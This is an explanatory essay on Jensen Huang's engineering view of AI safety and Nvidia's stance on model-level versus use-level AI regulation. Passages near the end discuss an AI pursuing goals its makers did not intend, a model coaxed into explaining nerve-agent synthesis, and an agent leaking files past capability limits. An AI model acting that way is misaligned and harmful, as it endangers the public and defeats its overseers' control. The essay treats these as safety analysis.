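# Jensen Huang on AI safety as engineering and on AI regulation

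## Jensen Huang, Nvidia and two ways of regulating AI

Jensen Huang is the co-founder, president and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing. He thinks engineers will make AI safe much as they made aircraft and cars safe, by testing and by building in layers of backup. He also wants the law to govern what people use AI for, through existing regulators, without regulating AI models themselves. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia announced on 23 November that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

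Huang was born in Taiwan, moved to the United States at nine and studied electrical engineering. In 1993 he and two other engineers founded Nvidia to make graphics chips for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. This turned out to suit the training of AI models, in which computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers to improve a model's outputs. At an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Huang described a GPU for data centres as a two-ton machine with one and a half million parts that draws 200,000 watts and costs $3 million (*NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, transcript, 2025).

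### Nvidia's place in the industry

At the same event, Huang described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure, models and, on top, applications such as medical tools or self-driving cars. Nvidia makes the chips and much of the software directly above them, especially CUDA, which programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's hardware. By Huang's count, the world has about 1.5 million AI models, of which the famous chatbots are four. Nvidia wants to sell to the builders of all of them. The layers also help explain the argument over regulation, because Huang wants the rules to apply to applications, while his opponents want some of them to apply to models.

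Nvidia now earns nearly all of its revenue from AI data centres. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres.

Nearly every leading AI developer buys or rents these chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI hardware. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang said that everything OpenAI does runs on Nvidia, and listed Anthropic, xAI, Google's Gemini and Thinking Machines among the developers whose models run on its platform.

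"Depends on Nvidia" is too strong for some of these companies, though. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and largely because of them it held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than any other company, Epoch AI estimates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company, which develops the Claude models, divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributed about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments to Google's chips, and noted that OpenAI plans to buy them too. Yet Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, and according to Forlini that computing runs on Nvidia's GPUs. A leading lab can move a good part of its work to other chips, but few could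 do without Nvidia altogether.

Nvidia also owns shares in its customers. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). It spent more than $70 billion on shares in partners and customers in its last full fiscal year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Critics call such deals circular because a customer can use Nvidia's money to buy Nvidia's chips. Huang answered on the Nvidia call that the investments spread the use of CUDA and give the company a stake in firms he expects to do extraordinarily well.

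Huang has a large financial interest in fast AI development. "Now, compute is revenue," he said when Nvidia published its results in August 2026. He meant the money that AI companies earn from computing, but the phrase is almost literally true for Nvidia. The company releases a new generation of chips every year and commits to suppliers long before orders arrive. If a law made labs wait before they trained or released their next model, some of those orders would probably come later, and some might not come at all. Nvidia warns investors that restrictions on AI models could delay or halt the deployment of systems that use its products. It also trains and releases its own models, so a law on models could apply to it directly.

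This interest is a reason to check Huang's arguments carefully, but they may still be right. The other side has interests too. Huang told Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", and critics make the same complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI, which have urged Washington to take the risks of the most advanced systems seriously. An established lab can afford compliance costs that might put a new one out of business, whereas Nvidia does better with many customers than with a few.

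Axios describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration. Part of the reason is that he has tied Nvidia to the administration's industrial aims. At the CSIS event, he praised President Trump's energy policy and repeated a promise to build half a trillion dollars' worth of AI supercomputers in the United States during Trump's term. He saw his job in Washington as explaining the technology and the unintended consequences of policies that look sensible. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang the day before it did.

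Congress has been less friendly. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that senators of both parties questioned Huang on 3 December 2026 about the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, and that he said he now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain them. Exactly a year earlier, at CSIS, he had joked that he would love to see somebody smuggle a two-ton GPU.

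### A hospital chatbot under two kinds of law

Suppose an AI lab trains a general chatbot and sells other organisations access to the model behind it. A hospital buys access, adds its own medical guidelines and some sample conversations, and offers the resulting chatbot to patients who want to know whether a symptom needs a doctor or how to take a medicine. The chatbot wrongly tells a patient on blood thinners that a common painkiller is safe to take with them, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Who is accountable for this, and to whom?

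Application-level regulation sets rules for a particular use of AI, such as a medical device or a self-driving car. A sector regulator, an agency that oversees one industry, usually enforces them. Here the rules apply to the patient-advice service. The hospital is responsible for it, along with any company that sold the hospital a finished product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software. If the service counted as a device, its maker might have to show the FDA that it was safe for its stated purpose before marketing it, and would have to report certain injuries afterwards. The hospital would answer to the health authorities and, in a malpractice suit, to the patient. All these duties begin when somebody decides to use the model for medical purposes. The lab that trained the model would have few or no duties to the health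 regulator, unless the lab itself had marketed the model for medical advice.

Model-level regulation sets rules for the AI model itself, such as testing or reporting duties, whatever people later use it for. Under this approach, the lab answers to an authority that oversees AI, and its duties can begin before the hospital has heard of the model. The authority might require the lab to test the model for dangerous abilities during training or before release, publish the results, and report serious incidents once the model is in use. The hospital would normally have no duties under such a law. It would still benefit if the lab had found and fixed the model's general tendency to give confident wrong answers, although probably nobody at that stage would have asked the model about this painkiller and these blood thinners.

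A health regulator is much better placed to catch the painkiller mistake, because it can have the finished service tested on questions that patients really ask, with the hospital's guidelines loaded. But suppose the same model has another fault, and a persistent user can coax it into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The FDA has little reason to look for that in a patient-advice tool, and the agencies that oversee banks, cars and aircraft have little reason to look for it in their industries' versions. Someone who uses the lab's chatbot directly, for a purpose that no agency supervises, may never come within a sector regulator's reach.

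A legislature can use both kinds of rule at once, and the European Union has done so in its AI Act. The model-level part covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it
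- tell the businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers must notify the European Commission and evaluate the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attackers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever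 is higher. The Act does not create a licensing system, so a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

In the hospital's case, these duties would stay with the lab. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Modifying a model with some guidelines and sample conversations uses far less. The duties of the hospital and its suppliers would instead come from the Act's separate rules on uses and from medical law.

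### Functional safety, human in the loop and Nvidia's work on cars

Huang's engineering view of AI safety, which he likes to illustrate with aircraft, draws on functional safety, the older discipline of keeping a system from causing harm when part of it malfunctions. Its practitioners assume that parts will fail. They list the ways a failure could hurt someone and rate each by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still recover. Worse ratings lead to stricter requirements for design and testing.

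For example, if the power steering sensor that measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel fails on a motorway, the steering motor must not swing the car into the next lane. An engineer might therefore fit a second sensor and have the system switch off the motor when the two readings disagree. The driver can still steer, but the wheel is harder to turn.

That method deals with parts that break. A self-driving car can also crash with every part in working order, for example if its software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. Carmakers have a separate safety standard for such cases, in which the system is doing what its designers built it to do. The chatbot's advice about the painkiller is a similar case, because no component failed and the model produced the wrong answer in the same way as it produces right ones.

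Another common safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can stop what an AI system does. A nurse who reads every answer before the patient sees it is in the loop, and so is a supervisor who can switch the service off, but only the nurse could have prevented the injury. To do that, the nurse would need enough time to read the answers properly and enough confidence to overrule them. A hospital that bought the chatbot to save staff time may not provide either.

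Nvidia knows these problems from its work on cars. It supplies computers and software to companies that build self-driving cars, but does not build the cars itself. In Nvidia's account of a panel at one of its own conferences, Danny Shapiro, its vice president of automotive, said the company had worked with the car industry for over two decades. Its approach uses one computer to train the driving software, another to test it in simulation, and a third in the vehicle to turn sensor data into driving decisions. In the simulator, engineers can set the weather and time of day, put a hazard in the road, and rerun the same scene on each new version of the software. They can repeat a near-collision thousands of times without putting anyone at risk.

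Mark Rosekind, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sat on the same panel. He explained that federal agencies oversee the vehicle, while states oversee its operator through driver education, insurance and licensing. He also welcomed a plan by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to build a testing platform for self-driving cars with the University of Michigan, because it would give the industry an independent and neutral place to test safety. So even in the field where Nvidia has most experience of safety engineering, an expert at its own event wanted someone other than the manufacturer to check the work. It is fairly clear what to test in a car, since everyone knows roughly what a car is for and what a crash looks like. It is much harder to say in advance what tests of a general-purpose AI model should cover, because a hospital, a bank and a teenager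 may all use the same model.

Huang favors regulating how AI is used while keeping development fast. Others, including the heads of leading labs that buy Nvidia's chips, want requirements that apply to frontier models before release or even during training.

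## Huang's case that AI safety is an engineering problem

Huang was already comparing AI with aircraft in October 2023. In *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2023), the hosts of Acquired, a podcast about technology companies, asked him what to do about the jobs AI will displace, and he answered that the first task was to keep AI safe. He argued that several industries had shown how to build safe systems. Planes fly with an autopilot, two pilots and air traffic control, and he thought the principles behind this, including "redundancy and diversity", also apply to self-driving cars and other AI.

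Redundancy means having several components that can do the same job, so that one failure does not cause harm. Diversity means building those components differently, so that one flaw does not disable all of them. An autopilot and a pilot are very different, so an electrical fault can disable the autopilot without disabling the pilot, and food poisoning can disable the pilot without affecting the autopilot.

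For language models that act more independently, Huang wanted a human in the loop for as long as that is sensible, which he expected to be a long time. He also said developers should collect data, train a new version, and test and validate it before releasing it, rather than let an AI "self-learn, improve, and change out in the wild".

Suppose the hospital's chatbot rewrote itself after every conversation. It passes the hospital's tests on Monday, but by Friday it has talked to a few thousand patients, some of whom insisted that their painkiller was fine, and nobody has tested the new version. Huang's rule would require the hospital to give patients the same model it tested. This is a fairly strong demand, and writing it into law would be model-level regulation, but Huang offered it as good engineering practice rather than as a law.

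By 2026 Huang was describing a similar cycle on a much larger scale. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, will produce a lot of data as they work, and that developers will train later models on the best of it. This still fits the 2023 rule if somebody tests each version before release, but a faster cycle leaves less time for testing.

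Huang's faith in testing comes partly from Nvidia's history. In 1997 the company had about six months of cash left, too little to make a trial chip, find the bugs and make another. It bought an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip before anyone has manufactured it, and used it to run its software and every game it had. Huang thinks each frame may have taken an hour to appear. Nvidia then sent the design straight to production, and the chip worked. But it supported only 8 of the 32 ways of blending colours in Microsoft's graphics standard, which Huang says he learned too late. The emulator had helped Nvidia find faults in the design but didn't help with features the design lacked.

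### What can go wrong

In January 2025, Cleo Abram, who makes optimistic explainer videos about technology, asked Huang what he worries about. His answer, in Sozai's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang's Vision for the Future*, covered three kinds of failure:

- **Harmful output.** The AI produces biased or toxic text, states falsehoods with great confidence, generates fake news or images, or impersonates a particular person.
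- **Poor performance.** The AI "wants to do the right thing" but does it badly. A self-driving car fails to detect something, or takes a turn too aggressively, and hurts somebody.
- **Breakdown.** The AI is about to prevent an accident when the machine around it fails.

Huang did not entirely separate broken parts from poor performance, and mentioned a broken sensor when discussing poor performance. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A spare sensor can take over from a broken one, but a second copy of software that misjudged a turn will probably misjudge it too.

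Impersonation differs from the rest because nothing has malfunctioned. When a fraudster clones somebody's voice, the product is working very well, and better engineering will make the imitation more convincing unless the developer also builds in a way to refuse or detect it.

Huang's remedy for AI breakdowns is modeled on aviation, which uses several layers of protection. A plane has three versions of its flight computer, two pilots, air traffic control, and other pilots watching out for those two. He said AI safety should likewise be "architected as a community". Each AI should work properly, but if it doesn't, it should fail without putting anyone in harm's way, and other safety and security systems should surround it.

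In the hospital, a second program might compare each of the chatbot's answers with a database of drug interactions, and a pharmacist might read the answers that the program flags. Such a scheme is attractive because no part of it has to be perfect, and nobody knows how to build a perfect chatbot.

Huang has since applied the same idea to cyberattacks. In May 2026 the CNBC presenter Becky Quick asked him about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the administration wanted to restrict to a small group while companies strengthened their defences. In the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he answered that the best defence is a very large number of cheap open-source models, "swarms of white blood cells", that detect intrusions and block them. He argued that a company can't count on having better AI than its attackers, but defenders together can count on having more of it. That is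 true, but if all the defenders run the same free model, an attacker who finds its blind spot can get past every one of them.

### How much three computers help

The same problem arises inside an aircraft, and some simple arithmetic shows how serious it can be. Suppose that a flight computer fails on 1 flight in 1,000. (The figure is only for illustration.) The plane carries three of them, and any one can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is

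1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one flight in a billion.

Now suppose that 5% of each computer's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a bug in their shared software or a fire in their compartment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its probability is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The other 95% of failures are still independent, and the chance that three of those coincide is below one in a billion, so it hardly affects the total. The plane therefore loses all its flight computers about once in 20,000 flights, some 50,000 times as often as in the first calculation.

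Three computers are still 20 times better than one. But a fourth computer of the same design would add almost nothing, because the shared fault would disable it too. Cutting the shared causes from 5% of failures to 1% would help much more, bringing the figure down to about 1 in 100,000. Engineers can do that by using different processors, having separate teams write the software, and installing the computers in different parts of the aircraft. So Huang is right to mention diversity along with redundancy.

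The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that a failed computer stops producing output. Some failed computers keep running and give wrong answers, so the plane needs a way to choose which answer to use. A common method is a majority vote among the three computers, but two faulty computers are enough to defeat it. If failures are independent, two computers fail on about 3 flights in a million, roughly 3,000 times as often as all three fail together.

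Chatbots also fail mostly by giving wrong answers, as the hospital's did about the painkiller. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer would remove some random errors, but a mistake learned in training may well appear all three times. A model from another company would be a better check, but the two have probably learned from much of the same text, so it isn't safe to assume that the shared part is as small as 5%.

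Nvidia's car software is an example of diversity. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Huang described a car that runs two driving systems in parallel, TechInformed reported. One is Alpamayo, an AI model that reasons about situations nobody has programmed in advance. The other is a more traditional system that follows rules. When Alpamayo is not very confident, a separate evaluator switches to the simpler system. The two are built differently so that they are unlikely to share many flaws. The design depends heavily on the evaluator, which may not switch systems when Alpamayo is confident but wrong.

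### The argument that speed brings safety

Huang's first argument is compatible with slow progress, since a cautious developer could add layers of backup and test each version for years. His second argument is that slowing down would make AI less safe. When some people were calling for a pause in generative AI development, he told Goldman Sachs that "we need to accelerate the development of AI as fast as possible", because "safety requires technology".

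Huang's favourite example is cars, which are much safer than those of earlier generations, an improvement he credits to technology. Anti-lock brakes, which he mentioned to the podcaster Joe Rogan, use sensors to detect when a wheel is about to lock and a computer to ease and reapply the brake many times a second, so that the driver can still steer. Carmakers could not have built them before small, fast computers existed, however cautious they were.

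The first of the three AI examples he gave Goldman Sachs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. People compare several answers to the same question and choose the best. Developers train a separate model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the predictor. The predictor is used mainly during training, and the user talks to the adjusted chatbot, although Goldman Sachs describes RLHF as a model that sits around the core model. A reviewer who knows medicine would mark down the answer about blood thinners, but one who doesn't might prefer it for being clear and friendly, and the predictor would then learn that preference.

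The second is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. For the painkiller question, it might fetch the page on blood thinners from the hospital's drug guide, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. This can still fail if the search finds the wrong page or the patient never mentions the blood thinners.

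Huang's other example was physics-informed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error while the laws of physics constrain what it can learn. A robot trained this way should not learn a way of walking that works only on an impossibly grippy floor. Huang described a related method to Abram, in which Nvidia's Cosmos model generates scenes for robots to learn from and the company's Omniverse software simulates the physics that keeps those scenes realistic. He compared the simulator to a document that a user gives a chatbot to keep its answers true.

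"We need a bunch more technology like that," Huang told Goldman Sachs, and it is hard to disagree. But this is a reason to speed up work on safety technology. It supports speeding up AI in general only if safety methods arrive at least as quickly as new dangers. Huang said something close to this at the Milken Institute, where he claimed that for every person trying to make AI smarter, ten are working to keep it safe, truthful and useful. He gave no source for the ratio, though much of his argument depends on it.

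On Rogan's podcast in December 2025, Huang gave a different reason to expect safety to keep up. He said AI had become perhaps 100 times more capable in two years, and that most people imagine that much power as something explosive. According to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025), he explained that developers use the added power to make the AI think before it answers. The model breaks a question into steps, looks things up, checks whether its answer is good enough, and does more research if it isn't. He expects much of the next thousandfold increase to be used the same way. He compared this to a car with a stronger engine, where much of the extra power goes into better handling.

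The argument has some merit. Models that check their work make fewer mistakes, and a second check might catch an error like the painkiller one. The argument also suits Nvidia, since a model that reasons for longer needs more computing. Huang estimated at the Milken Institute that an AI that reasons, plans and uses tools needs about a thousand times as much computing as one that only generates an answer.

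Rogan identified a weakness in Huang's case when he remarked that Huang was defining safety as accuracy and functionality. Huang agreed that he meant an AI that does what people expect of it. An accurate answer is safe for a patient with a medical question, but greater accuracy makes an answer more dangerous when the user wants to make a nerve agent, and the same extra thinking improves both answers. Huang knows that AI's power has other uses. When Rogan raised military AI a minute later, Huang said he was glad that start-ups were working on it.

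Huang also argues that moving fast makes AI safer, because faults show up in use. At the Milken Institute, he said engineers can't think of every way a product might malfunction, so they have to try it out in the marketplace. People find ways to make a chatbot misbehave, and the company fixes the faults they expose. He called this "unfortunate but true". This is in slight tension with his 2023 advice to test and validate first, though a sensible developer would do both.

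Learning from use works best when failures are frequent, visible and fairly mild, as most chatbot errors are, and works badly when a failure does enormous damage the first time. Huang thinks such surprises are unlikely because progress is gradual. Ticong (2025), in *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan*, quotes him as expecting each developer to be "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", so that other powerful systems could spot an outlier and keep it in check. If he is wrong about the pace, learning from use becomes much riskier, and going faster adds to the risk.

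### An AI that wants to do the right thing

Huang's methods address many kinds of failure. Redundancy protects against broken parts, and diversity protects against flaws that identical parts would share. Testing, human feedback and retrieval reduce bad answers and bad driving, while people and other systems catch some of the remaining errors. Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, but guardrails that block dangerous requests help, and Huang is right that they have improved.

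The scheme has no separate category for an AI that pursues something its makers did not want. When Huang told Abram about poor performance and breakdowns, he described an AI that wants to do a good job and fails. "Wants" may be only a manner of speaking, but the description assumes that the AI has the goal its makers intended. Redundancy depends on the same assumption, since three flight computers protect a plane because all three work to keep it in the air.

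Quick put this to Huang in May 2026, after he said that making AI safe is "no different than making an airplane safe". She replied that an airplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground. He answered with guardrails and the lessons of the marketplace, which help if the AI's bad behaviour shows up early and in small ways. Later he said he doesn't share the worry because AI is not alive or conscious, and because its builders know how it works, or they could not keep improving it. But a program can pursue a goal without being conscious, as a chess program does when it plays to win. And a developer can know how to train a better model without being able to predict what it will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

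Some of his safeguards would be useful even against an AI with the wrong goal. A person who must approve each action can still refuse, and software can still limit what an agent is able to do. On Fridman's podcast, Huang described such a limit in OpenShell, Nvidia's security software for AI agents. An agent may be able to read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, and Nvidia's rule is that it should have at most two of these abilities at any time. An agent that can read a company's files and run code, but can't send anything out, can't leak the files even if a hacker has taken control of it. The rule leaves gaps, because an agent that can read the payroll file and send email can leak the file without running any code. This is presumably why Nvidia also adds access controls.

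## Regulating uses through existing agencies, and Nvidia's record in Washington

Huang proposed that existing agencies regulate AI according to its use. In November 2023 he told Goldman Sachs that AI will "come into the world as a product or service", and most products and services already have a regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would oversee AI in cars, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) AI in planes, and the FDA AI in things people consume. He rejected a "universal, galactic, planetary" system for governing all AI because he thought nobody could know enough about these technologies to run one.

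This argument is strong for finished products. The car regulator has decades of crash data and can order a recall, and a new AI agency would have to build up the same expertise in cars, then in drugs and aircraft. But an agency that oversaw only frontier models would need to know how to test them for dangerous abilities, not how brakes or blood thinners work. Without such an agency, the car, aviation and drug regulators would each have to learn to do this testing separately, or do without it.

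Ten months earlier Huang had sounded less sure that existing rules were enough. Mukherjee and Nellis, in *Nvidia CEO says AI will need regulation, social norms*, reported that at a January 2023 event in Stockholm he said engineering bodies would need to set standards for building safe AI, much as medical bodies set rules for practising medicine, and that the social and legal norms for using AI "have to be developed". In both months he thought of law mainly as governing how people use AI, but by November he expected existing frameworks to supply the rules. The Goldman Sachs account of his views includes no role for common engineering standards.

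### Dally's testimony

Nvidia set out its position most fully between those two dates, on 12 September 2023, when its chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified to a Senate subcommittee that was trying to write an AI law. The chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had just circulated a framework for one. Their framework would require companies developing high-risk AI to have a licence, and an independent oversight body would enforce the law together with other agencies. It also called for openness about what models can and can't do, export controls, and legal liability for AI companies whose products cause certain harms.

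Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, began from the same principle as Huang. A medical chatbot must comply with the FDA's rules, and a bank that uses AI to decide on loans must obey lending law. Dally went further by arguing that AI-enabled services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", as driving, flying, medicine, banking, engineering and legal services are.

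He was more cautious in person. He told the senators that such services "could be" subject to enhanced licensing and certification "when necessary", according to the hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

Dally and Blumenthal meant different things by a licence. Dally's licence would apply to the service, so the hospital in the earlier example might need one for its patient-advice chatbot, but the lab that trained the underlying model would not. Under the senators' framework, the lab might need one if the government counted its work as high-risk development. Dally took no position on the framework, in writing or in person. Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass one.

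Dally treated frontier models as a special case. He defined them as gigantic next-generation models that "vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today", and he excluded ChatGPT and its rivals because millions of users had already explored them. He warned that frontier models might have new abilities that are hard to detect, so developers must not "unleash" them before they are safe, reliable and "doing exactly what we want them to do". He encouraged policymakers to work with industry on these concerns. He didn't say whether the law should require any tests, and his definition covered no model then in public use.

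Dally was much less worried about AI escaping human control. "Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality," he wrote, referring to AI that could do most kinds of mental work. He argued that an AI "can only affect what its outputs are connected to". A chatbot may be able to explain how to fly a plane, but it can't take one over unless somebody gives it access to the controls. People decide how much power an AI has, and they can keep a human in the loop wherever they like. When Blumenthal remarked that science fiction has a way of coming true, Dally replied that critical applications should have a person between the AI's output and the harm.

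This reasoning supports regulating applications of AI, because if the danger comes from what people connect an AI to, the law should deal with whoever makes the connection. It fits less well with Dally's warning about frontier models, since an AI that "can do only what we train it to do", as he also wrote, shouldn't have unexpected abilities. He partly acknowledged this problem by conceding that developers can't predict everything a model will do, but argued that the way they build and connect it still limits the results.

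Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Dally on where a law should draw the line. He said it depends on the application. A model that chooses a medical procedure can kill a patient, whereas one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste some power and make people uncomfortable. Ossoff then raised a harder case, a model that helps an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction and is easy to copy once trained. Dally agreed that even very large models fit on a USB drive. He concluded that governments can effectively regulate "the use of the model and the deployment", but would struggle to regulate its creation, because developers would go abroad.

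That argument is better than the one about knowledge, because it applies even to an expert regulator. But the USB drive is also a problem for rules on use. Someone who takes a model home to design a weapon won't apply to the FDA for a licence, and a regulator's last easy chance to find the danger was probably before the lab released the model.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sat beside Dally and drew the opposite lesson from aviation. He said the FAA must certify that a new Boeing plane is safe before United Airlines can fly it, and that a future "GPT-12" could need similar approval before release. Smith wanted existing agencies to keep their powers. The FDA would still approve drugs, but it and every other agency that protects people's rights would need to learn to assess AI.

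Smith was right about how aviation is regulated. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the airline that operates it, so Huang's favourite example of safety includes something like both kinds of regulation. It is harder to decide what to test in a general-purpose AI model than in an airliner, but it is still hard to cite aviation as an example for AI safety and leave out the approval of the aircraft.

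Dally also told the senators that safe AI would require cooperation on norms and regulations among all the major powers, "or it will not be effective". Two months later Huang ridiculed planetary governance. The two statements can be reconciled, since countries can agree on norms without creating a world regulator. But Dally's condition was very demanding, and a government that waited for every major power to take part might never act.

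### Promises instead of rules

On the day of the hearing, Nvidia also signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, announced the decision in *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had backed the same eight commitments in July, and seven other companies signed with Nvidia. The signatories promised, among other things, to test the safety and abilities of their AI products before deploying them and to protect their models against hackers and disloyal insiders. The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulations were in place.

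Several of these promises are model-level duties, so Nvidia was willing to accept such duties as long as they were voluntary. Finkle even wrote that making sure new and exceptionally large models are accurate and safe "is a natural role for regulators", and attributed the suggestion to Dally. That goes beyond what Dally told the Senate and is probably the closest Nvidia has come to endorsing model-level regulation.

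In 2024 Nvidia also voluntarily joined a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups organised by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. According to The Fast Mode, Nvidia planned to contribute computing resources, its open-source safety tools and its experience of managing AI risks.

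Nvidia doesn't seem to have published formal comments on AI rules to NIST, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency or the White House science office in 2024 or 2025. The closest equivalent is its written answers to a House subcommittee after a June 2025 hearing. A congressman had asked whether Congress should ban foreign adversaries from controlling data centres. NVIDIA (2025) answered that the country already had robust cybersecurity laws, that the company had found no gaps in them, and that any further measure "should be narrowly-tailored to a specific issue". The answer concerned data centres, not AI models, but Huang has taken much the same position on AI.

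### The AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia was far more combative when a binding rule threatened its sales. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have used export licences to control the spread of advanced AI. Under the rule, eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips more or less freely, most other countries could buy them up to a limit, and adversaries such as China could get almost none.

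The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of its most advanced closed models, those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Weights already published for anyone to download were exempt. This was model-level regulation, because the duty depended on how much computation was used to train the model, not on what the buyer meant to do with it.

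Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would protect against the national security risks of AI without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Nvidia had lobbied against the policy along with Microsoft and Oracle. It had a lot to lose because, as Fortune (2025) noted, it earned more abroad than in the United States.

In Nvidia's published response, Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". He argued that it wouldn't improve American security, since it covered technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs, and that it would weaken the country's lead by stifling competition. He also praised the federal government for having "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers and software. He didn't mention model weights or say how the government should stop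 a hostile state from obtaining a dangerous model.

Companies had 120 days to comply, and during that time Huang urged Trump to change the rule. In Washington on 30 April, he said that the country needed to "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world" (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Huang praised the decision at a trade show in Taipei, where he said Trump had realised that the old rule pursued "exactly the wrong goal" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). By then, officials were considering replacing the rule with a system of agreements between governments.

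### American buyers first

Nvidia next opposed the GAIN AI Act, which senators hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before they could get a licence to sell them to "countries of concern", according to Reuters' *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang after discussion about export controls*. Nvidia argued that this would restrict competition around the world, and Gizmodo noted that the company brought up the Diffusion Rule when criticising the act. Congress left the act out of the defence bill in December 2025.

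That month Huang met Trump and a group of Republican senators. Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* that Huang told reporters he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". The GAIN AI Act would have more or less required Nvidia to serve American companies first, but Huang evidently preferred to let Nvidia decide the order itself.

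This bill and the Diffusion Rule both restricted who could buy Nvidia's chips. A company can oppose such restrictions and still accept safety tests for models, or the reverse. We can therefore learn little about how Huang would regulate AI itself from Nvidia's campaign against the bill, or from most of its campaign against the Diffusion Rule.

### State laws and a federal standard

On the same visit, Huang told reporters that "state-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt", and that this would be a national security concern, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Legislators in at least 30 states were considering bills with different standards for disclosure, bias, transparency and safety. Huang favoured a single federal standard.

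He has a reasonable point about the burden. A small company that sells the same chatbot in every state might have to label its answers one way in California and another in Texas, and pay lawyers to keep track of the changes.

A federal standard usually comes with preemption, in which federal law replaces state laws on the same matter. How well this protects the public depends on the federal law. If Congress required frontier developers to test their models and report the results, a national rule would replace many partial ones, but preemption alone would remove the state rules without replacing them. This was a real possibility in 2025, because none of that year's many AI bills in Congress had become law by early December, Brown reported. Huang called for a federal standard but did not specify what developers would have to do to meet it.

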